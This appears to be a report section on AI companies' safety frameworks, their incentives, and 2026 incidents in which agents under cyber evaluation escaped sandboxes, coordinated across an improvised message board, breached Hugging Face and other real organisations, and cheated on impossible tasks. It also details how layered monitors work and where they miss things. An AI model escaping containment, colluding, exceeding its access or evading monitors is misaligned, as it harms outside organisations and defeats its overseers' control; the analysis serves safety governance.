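A company that measures its own models has a reason to avoid a result that would be expensive to act on. The invented figures in the previous section illustrate how large this effect can be. A crossing without safeguards causes a loss of 1,000. A filter costs 10 and prevents half of that loss, while a pause costs 400 and prevents 80 per cent of it.

Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the model has crossed the threshold, and that the company would suffer 5 per cent of any harm but pay the full cost of either measure.

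| | Expected harm prevented | Company's share of that benefit | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 0.9 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 450 | 22.5 | 10 |
| Pause | 0.9 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 720 | 36 | 400 |

If these were the only two options, either measure would be better for society than doing nothing. For a company that considered only its own losses, the filter would be worth more than twice its cost, but the pause would cost far more than it was worth. Its staff could honestly report that a threshold had been crossed if that led to a filter, but they would have a strong reason to look for doubts if it led to a pause. Real managers also care about their reputation and other people, which narrows the gap between 36 and 400 but may not close it.

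Karnofsky described this pressure at Anthropic, whose leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state hackers at that point. He saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be much the same.

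The pressure to avoid a pause affected judgments about safeguards as well as capability tests, because Anthropic could also avoid a pause by finding that its protections were on track to be strong enough. The safeguard requirement stopped motivating useful work, because staff could either attempt projects that would probably fail or make small improvements and hope the threshold was still far away.

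GPT-5.3-Codex may be another example of this pressure. OpenAI accepted the High label, which triggered filters and identity checks, but it interpreted its rule narrowly for controls on its own staff's use of the model. No public evidence shows that cost was the reason.

### The removal of Anthropic's pause commitment

Karnofsky began pushing for a new policy in February 2025, and Anthropic adopted version 3.0 a year later. He argues that a promise to pause unilaterally was never a good idea, because some companies close behind Anthropic would use the pause to overtake it. He also thinks a company leading the race is better placed to propose that everyone slow down than one that has dropped back. He accepts that a unilateral pause might one day be right, but doubts that anyone can define the circumstances in advance, since they depend on politics and on what evidence would persuade others.

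#### The escape clauses

Anthropic's promise always had an exception, and Williams and Freund trace how it grew. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to make a substantial effort to persuade the US government to regulate the risk.

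Anthropic could have kept the promise and used this exception when the time came. Karnofsky thinks the public would have ignored the announcement, and other developers would have learned that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He also thinks staff could not work towards two incompatible plans, one based on what would make the risk very low and the other on what they could achieve.

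#### Was it a promise?

Many people had understood the policy as a promise to stop. Anthropic had described it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments after the change and complained that the company had made the pause sound more binding than it was.

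These critics are right about the impression Anthropic gave, and Karnofsky concedes that the company was responsible for it. He also says that a policy should be open to revision, and that people should judge each change on its merits without presuming that a looser commitment is worse. That is reasonable for most company policies, but this one was partly meant to tell outsiders what Anthropic would do under pressure. A promise gives them little assurance if the company can withdraw it when it becomes hard to keep, even if it has good reasons.

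Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, had mixed views of the new policy. At first they viewed it rather negatively, mainly because dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a more credible warning to governments than a report that admitted the risk was too high but still justified release.

They became more positive after studying the details. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a commitment that the company won't keep. They also value the new Risk Reports, especially because these cover models in internal use. But they worry that other developers will copy the weaker promises without the added transparency.

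Williams and Freund also write that Anthropic's old policy started with strong requirements, which the company could lower if competitors did less. Anthropic now starts with weaker requirements and raises them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. Both approaches could lead to the same safeguards, but a company that makes no changes keeps the strong requirements only under the old one.

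The main disagreement is over what made the old commitment effective. Karnofsky thinks staff worked hard on ASL-3 because leaders had publicly backed a clear goal and missing it would have been embarrassing. If so, a published goal can work without the threat of a pause. But Anthropic built its filter while that threat still existed, so the ASL-3 case cannot show whether embarrassment alone would have been enough.

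### What independent assessments measure

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four areas, which count equally towards the total. The researchers scored each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent, giving 25 for partial treatment and 75 for substantial treatment. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". One researcher made the initial assessment for three of the areas and another for governance, and two others checked the results.

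| Developer | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks and setting limits | Safeguards and monitoring | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

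The last row shows the score a company would get if it matched the best existing practice on every criterion. That score is three times the median, so most developers could improve a great deal by adopting commitments their competitors have already made.

The scores are particularly low for the promises that matter most after a trigger fires. No developer scored above 50 per cent on having a clear policy to halt development when safeguards are inadequate, and eight scored 25 per cent or less. None scored above 10 per cent on setting a measurable standard for its protections against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6 per cent. OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned this kind of safeguard.

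These numbers measure what companies have written down, and a company could score well while ignoring its own framework. xAI promised to share evaluation results but then released its model Grok 4 without a model card. An earlier draft of xAI's framework set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests. The final version, published the month after Grok 4's release, left those thresholds out. xAI's motive is unclear from the timing, but outsiders could no longer judge the company against the thresholds.

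The choice of method also affects the ranking. SaferAI put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. SaferAI's standard is deliberately demanding, so a low score doesn't mean a company's models are unsafe. SaferAI staff had also helped write the framework of G42, another company in the study.

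### Possible remedies

Outside evaluators could do the measuring instead of people who would suffer from a positive result. But they need the right to publish their findings, and none of the twelve frameworks that SaferAI assessed contained a promise not to interfere with outside findings. Better measurement would not have settled the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex. Government testers had early access to the model, and AISI reported its jailbreak, but the dispute was about what OpenAI's rule required. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* notes that no independent body can resolve such disputes before a model's release. An evaluator with the authority to decide whether the company had met its conditions would be able to resolve them.

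Outside reviewers could also examine Anthropic's Risk Reports, but Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 required an independent review only when Anthropic had significantly redacted a report on a "highly capable" model. Otherwise, the company mostly judges its own work. Karnofsky says Anthropic wants to start regular reviews much sooner, but has little experience with them and struggles to find reviewers without ties to its staff. He also fears that an unreasonable reviewer could do harm, because Anthropic could not publicly rebut criticism based on confidential details. Any reviewer independent enough to be useful would pose that risk.

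Legal duties can make breaking a promise more damaging for a company, but *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* says it remains unclear what counts as a violation of SB 53. Nolan reports that Johnston called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A law that set the same minimum safeguards for every developer would do more, since it would also remove the fear that careful companies would fall behind careless ones. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to campaign harder for such rules. Karnofsky expects legislators to be more willing to require measures that some developers already use, so voluntary safeguards could still make legislation more likely.

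He therefore thinks companies should promise safeguards that are ambitious but within reach. Anthropic now publishes such goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as non-binding. The history of ASL-3 supports this approach, because the filter was difficult but possible, while the higher security standard mostly produced confusion and pressure. Williams and Freund suggest adding commitments that Anthropic could keep whatever its rivals do, such as minimum staffing for safety goals and board approval before it releases models above a certain capability.

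The security goals on Anthropic's roadmap are easier to keep because the company chooses them partly by what it can afford. But the defences it can afford may not stop a thief working for a government, so Anthropic could meet every goal and still be unable to protect a model from such a thief.

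## Which safeguards must be in place before testing begins?

Safeguards added only after a test result come too late to prevent harm caused by the test itself. In 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into the systems of real organisations before anyone had a result to act on.

### Testing a car and testing an AI agent

The research group AI Impacts had warned about this assumption three years earlier. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) describes a common kind of policy proposal, in which a company builds a product, evaluates it, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. This process suits cars, because a faulty brake line endangers the public only once the car is on the road.

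Korzekwa gives two reasons why the same approach fails for advanced AI. First, nobody can reliably predict from tests how a finished system will behave in use. Second, a capable system may gain influence outside its test environment, so the public is at risk from development onwards. He argues that an escape might not take great ability, since simple tricks fool people and self-spreading malware has existed for decades.

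His evidence in 2023 came mostly from small systems, such as a game-playing program that exploited a glitch to raise its score. The incidents of 2026 support his second reason much more directly. He offered no replacement policy and thought product-style rules could still be useful alongside other measures.

### OpenAI's July evaluation

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. The models ran as agents, meaning they used tools and worked through many steps on their own. According to OpenAI's technical report, a research model that the company never intended to release was responsible for most of what followed. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

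OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests in its products, to measure the models' full ability. The agents also lacked the products' usual instructions and automatic review of risky actions. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) adds that OpenAI was not running its monitors for misaligned behaviour, such as deception or unauthorised actions. That left the sandbox, an isolated computing environment, as the main protection. The agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they could reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages, and some got out of the sandbox through it.

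Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July and gave the agents access to private data and administrator control of some systems.

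OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests first.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
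| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of the package service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unknown AI agent | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to connect the attack with its tests | OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and informed Hugging Face |

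Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI knew its models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had also contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI locked down the research models' weights by 23 July, ten days after the attack ended.

Most of this timeline comes from OpenAI. The outside researchers did not check the company's report or its repairs, and OpenAI set the dates they could investigate. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. But the timeline is unflattering to OpenAI, whose staff traced suspicious activity to the right test two weeks before the breach and let the test continue.

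A rule requiring safeguards before release would not have helped, since OpenAI had no plans to release the main model. The ExploitGym score also could not have triggered better isolation in time, because the agents escaped while OpenAI was still measuring it.

### An internet connection that nobody knew was open

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. These runs affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April.

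Anthropic was testing whether its models could break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. It had removed the classifiers and monitoring it uses in its products but kept the models' safety training. Irregular, an outside firm, ran the test environments. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environments were connected to the live internet, although the models were told they had no internet access.

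In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained passwords and several hundred rows of a company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems during the roughly one hour it was available. A third model, which Anthropic used only for research, stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but only after breaking into one company's application. Opus 4.7 had reached the same conclusion and continued, while Mythos 5 had reached it and then persuaded itself otherwise. Anthropic admits that three models are too few to show that newer ones behave better.

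Anthropic began its review on 23 July, halted all cyber evaluations that day and identified the three incidents by 24 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

Occasional spot checks would probably have missed these runs too. A reviewer who read 1,000 of the 141,006 records at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of picking at least one of the six. Checking the internet connection before the first test would have been far easier than finding the six runs afterwards.

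Two other large developers have had similar problems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Meta also revealed that its models had accessed real organisations during evaluations. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* includes Google in a series of reports of AI misbehaviour. These brief mentions suggest the problem is widespread, but give little detail about which protections failed or who noticed.

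### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first strengthened isolation. It now requires high-risk code written by models to run inside virtual machines, which separate the code from the underlying computer. Two independent layers of network controls must surround these machines. OpenAI also removed the shared package service from its test environments.

OpenAI then replaced the live internet with an "offline world", a stored copy of web pages in which models can practise browsing. On 20 September, a model in training found a misconfiguration that let it out of this environment. The model reached a chatbot run by another company, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI paused its frontier training for 11 days and set teams of its strongest models to look for other ways out.

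OpenAI had kept some connections for logging, authentication and performance measurements. Business Standard quotes the company as saying that its agents found weaknesses in "almost every one of these services". But according to an OpenAI statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from the monitors. A model that exploited the weaknesses in the isolation would therefore probably set off an alarm.

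OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company had previously focused its monitoring on internal use and large training runs, so some work in which models used tools went unmonitored. By late October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI monitored every evaluation and reinforcement learning run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and most work with models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

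In November, OpenAI said that the protections it relies on change as a model passes its safety reviews. During research, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it cannot yet trust the model to behave well. Once employees use a model for practical work, the model needs access to real systems, so its good behaviour and the controls built into the product matter more. At the review between these stages, the company should therefore check whether it has enough evidence of good behaviour to relax the isolation.

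### Can an alarm come early enough?

OpenAI tested its new monitoring by replaying the recorded activity from July. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, as Business Today reports. In the September incident, monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

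Detection prevents harm if the people responsible can receive the alert, decide what to do and stop the model in time. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. In the replay, that would have left more than 29 hours to stop the agents. A 30-minute delay would matter much more once an attack had started. The Decoder reports that the agents took roughly 17,600 actions against Hugging Face over two and a half days, an average of almost 150 every half-hour.

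Faster harm would leave no such margin. The software that Mythos 5 published was available for about an hour before the site's own security removed it. If an alert and a decision had each taken 30 minutes, the response would have come at about the same time as the removal. To prevent harm that fast, a company has to keep the model off the internet entirely or stop it automatically. OpenAI is working on tools that would end a test if nobody responds to an alert.

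The replay is weaker evidence than the September incident. OpenAI ran it itself, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check. The company had also improved its monitoring by studying the same behaviour it then replayed. An earlier OpenAI replay of different incidents missed some unwanted actions, though the company judged them all to be of low severity. Above all, a replay can show that an alert would have sounded, but not that people would have acted on it. On 27 June, staff received an alert and did not stop the test.

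In September, by contrast, the monitors caught a real, unplanned escape, and people responded. But the model had reached an outside system, so the alarm limited the incident without preventing it. A single success also can't show how many escapes the monitors would miss.

#### Why the monitors work in layers

Serious incidents are so rare that even an accurate monitor would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor had checked Anthropic's 141,006 runs, caught the six with serious incidents and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest. It would have raised about 1,410 false alarms, and only one alert in 236 would have been real. If staff had to pause a test for each alert, they would soon want to switch the monitor off.

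OpenAI runs simple checks first and more intensive ones later, according to Diario TI. Classifiers first look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. A second model reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions, and a separate investigating agent can then examine the full history. For sensitive work, another automated step compares the history with network records before alerting a person. If the later steps dismissed 99 per cent of the false alarms in the example and kept all six real ones, people would have to review about 20 alerts.

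The classifiers in the first step can miss new kinds of misbehaviour, so OpenAI also sends the second step a random 5 per cent of the activity they did not flag. This helps the company find blind spots over time, but it would have only a 1 in 20 chance of catching any particular incident that the classifiers missed.

### Three ways to start a safeguard

A developer can keep a safeguard on at all times, start it when a forecast or the amount of computing power used in training suggests that a model may be dangerous, or wait for a test result before starting it. A safeguard that starts only after a test result cannot protect anyone from the test itself. For example, a test of whether a model can break out of a network must use a network secure enough to contain a model with that ability.

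For other safeguards, the choice depends on how much protection the developer would lose by waiting. Suppose a safeguard costs c per month to run. If the developer waits for a test result, the safeguard is ready T months after a model becomes dangerous. If it starts early, the safeguard is already running W months before that point, so the developer pays for an extra W + T months. Let h be the expected harm from each unprotected month, and r the share of it that the safeguard prevents. Starting early is worthwhile when:

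r × h × T > c × (W + T)

With the invented values c = 1, h = 6 and r = 0.5, the left side is 3T, so starting early is worthwhile if W is less than 2T. It is therefore worthwhile to have a safeguard running up to two months early if it takes a month to add, and up to three years early if it takes 18 months. This is the timing condition for triggers, but it also accounts for the downside of being early.

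If the harm requires a public release, the developer can hold the model back until the safeguard is ready, so T is zero and there is no reason to start early. If the harm is irreversible, h has to include all its later consequences, because someone who steals a model in the first unprotected month can use it for years.

The table applies these considerations to three safeguards.

| | Isolation during training and tests | Security for model weights | Filters against misuse |
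|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm without it | Attacks on outside organisations or on the developer itself | Anyone with the weights can use the model without restrictions | Users get dangerous help |
| Can the developer undo the harm? | Partly: it can stop the test, but cannot recover data already spread | No | Partly: it can block further answers |
| Time to build | Hours to close one connection, weeks or more to rebuild a research system | Often many months | Shorter, if the technique already exists |
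| Main cost | Slower research and less realistic tests | Staff time and awkward working conditions | Blocked legitimate requests |
| Ease of detecting a failure | Fairly easy, if the environment should have no outside traffic | Hard, because the original stays in place | Moderate, through monitoring of use |
| When to start | Before the first run with tools | By forecast or computing power | After a test result, but before release |

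#### Isolation

Isolation needs to be in place first because it protects people from the test, but it doesn't have to be equally strict for every model. A model that only answers multiple-choice questions cannot attack a website, however much it knows about hacking. Once testers give it tools that run code, the possible harm depends on what those tools can reach. Testers know what access the model will have before they start, so they can match the isolation to it without measuring the model's capabilities.

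Monitoring should begin at the same time. Testers have to remove a model's refusals and filters, but they can keep monitoring it. OpenAI and Anthropic ran their cyber tests without the filters or much of their usual monitoring. Keeping the monitors on would have used computing power but would not have lowered any model's score, provided the monitors raised alarms only when a model left the test environment. Because the refusals and filters are off, a company cannot rely on its release safeguards during testing. Anthropic believes that those safeguards would have blocked what its models did, and acknowledges that testing without them is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

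#### Security for the weights

Basic security should protect every valuable model, but defences against the most capable thieves are expensive and slow to build. A developer can start building them when it plans a training run, based on the computing power it plans to use or a forecast from earlier models. Computing power, unlike a test score, does not depend on how well testers draw out a model's abilities. The EU's code of practice already bases its security duties mainly on a model's legal category, which usually depends on computing power.

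Computing power is a crude guide to a model's behaviour. OpenAI describes the research model behind most of the July attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the research model was much more active because OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. A rule based on computing power would have covered both models, which is good enough for security because either would be valuable to a thief, but it would not have helped identify which one needed closer monitoring.

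OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 calls for the fullest protection only once a model under development reaches the Critical level, when its weights already exist. Starting this late limits what safeguards can achieve. In its July response, OpenAI moved copies of the research models into restricted storage within days, which makes later theft harder but would not have secured any copies already taken.

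#### Filters against misuse

A test result is a reasonable trigger for a filter, as long as the developer hosts the model and controls when people get access. A biology test can show which answers are dangerous, and engineers can design the filter to block those. Filtering every model from the start would block legitimate biologists from using models too weak to help an attacker. OpenAI and Anthropic have both added filters before release without proof that the model had crossed a threshold.

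A company that plans to publish a model's weights has to decide before training whether to leave dangerous material out of the data, so it needs a forecast of the model's capabilities instead of a test result.

### The case against permanent safeguards

Permanent safeguards cost money even when no dangerous model exists, partly because monitoring needs extra computing power. eWeek argues that such costs will make it harder for new companies to build frontier models, and that customers will wait longer for new agents. Outside testers would also have to pay for stronger isolation, which could leave fewer firms able to check developers' claims.

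The controls can also slow safety research. After the August restrictions on Astra, many of OpenAI's experiments had to wait until engineers moved them to safer systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work when moving experiments. Other developers could do the same, but even prioritized work would be delayed.

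Isolation can also make tests less informative. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers internet access useful for teaching models to browse. Engadget quotes the company as saying that the live internet isn't necessary for training or for "most evaluation", which implies that some evaluations do need it. The experiments on evaluation awareness suggest that a model might also behave differently in an artificial setting. Anthropic wants a broader discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks. One answer would be to use the offline copy first and allow supervised access to particular sites only when a test can't work without them.

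A more serious objection is that a permanent safeguard may address the wrong problem. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejected descriptions of OpenAI's models as "rogue". Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes her as blaming faulty reward functions in a task OpenAI had directed the models to do. She added that few people understand the limits of sandboxing. If she is right, companies could spend heavily on stronger sandboxes when fixing the tasks would help more.

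OpenAI's own figures partly support her view. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 have never been solved by any of its models, and some of these may be impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing the impossible tasks might have prevented much of the search for ways to cheat, with very little downside. Anthropic similarly thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if their instructions had clearly stated which systems were part of the test.

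But Khlaaf's description is incomplete, because Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. Developers also cannot repair every task in advance. Nobody at OpenAI had intended to set impossible tasks, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew the connection was open. Isolation and monitoring are useful because they can still work when the company has made a mistake it doesn't yet know about.

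Security controls should not take all the effort, however. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI has also begun to penalise cheating and unauthorised actions during training. It found that both had become more common over the training runs behind the July incident, partly because models sometimes earned rewards for them.

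Permanent safeguards can also outlast their usefulness. OpenAI intends to keep frontier training offline until its other protections "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that it has not said what improvements would be enough. Without a stated condition, the company could lift the restriction as soon as it became inconvenient, or keep it for years after it had stopped helping. OpenAI already runs continuous tests in which strong models try to break out, and the results could form part of the condition. It could state in advance how many failed attempts it would require before reconnecting anything, by which models and with how much computing power.
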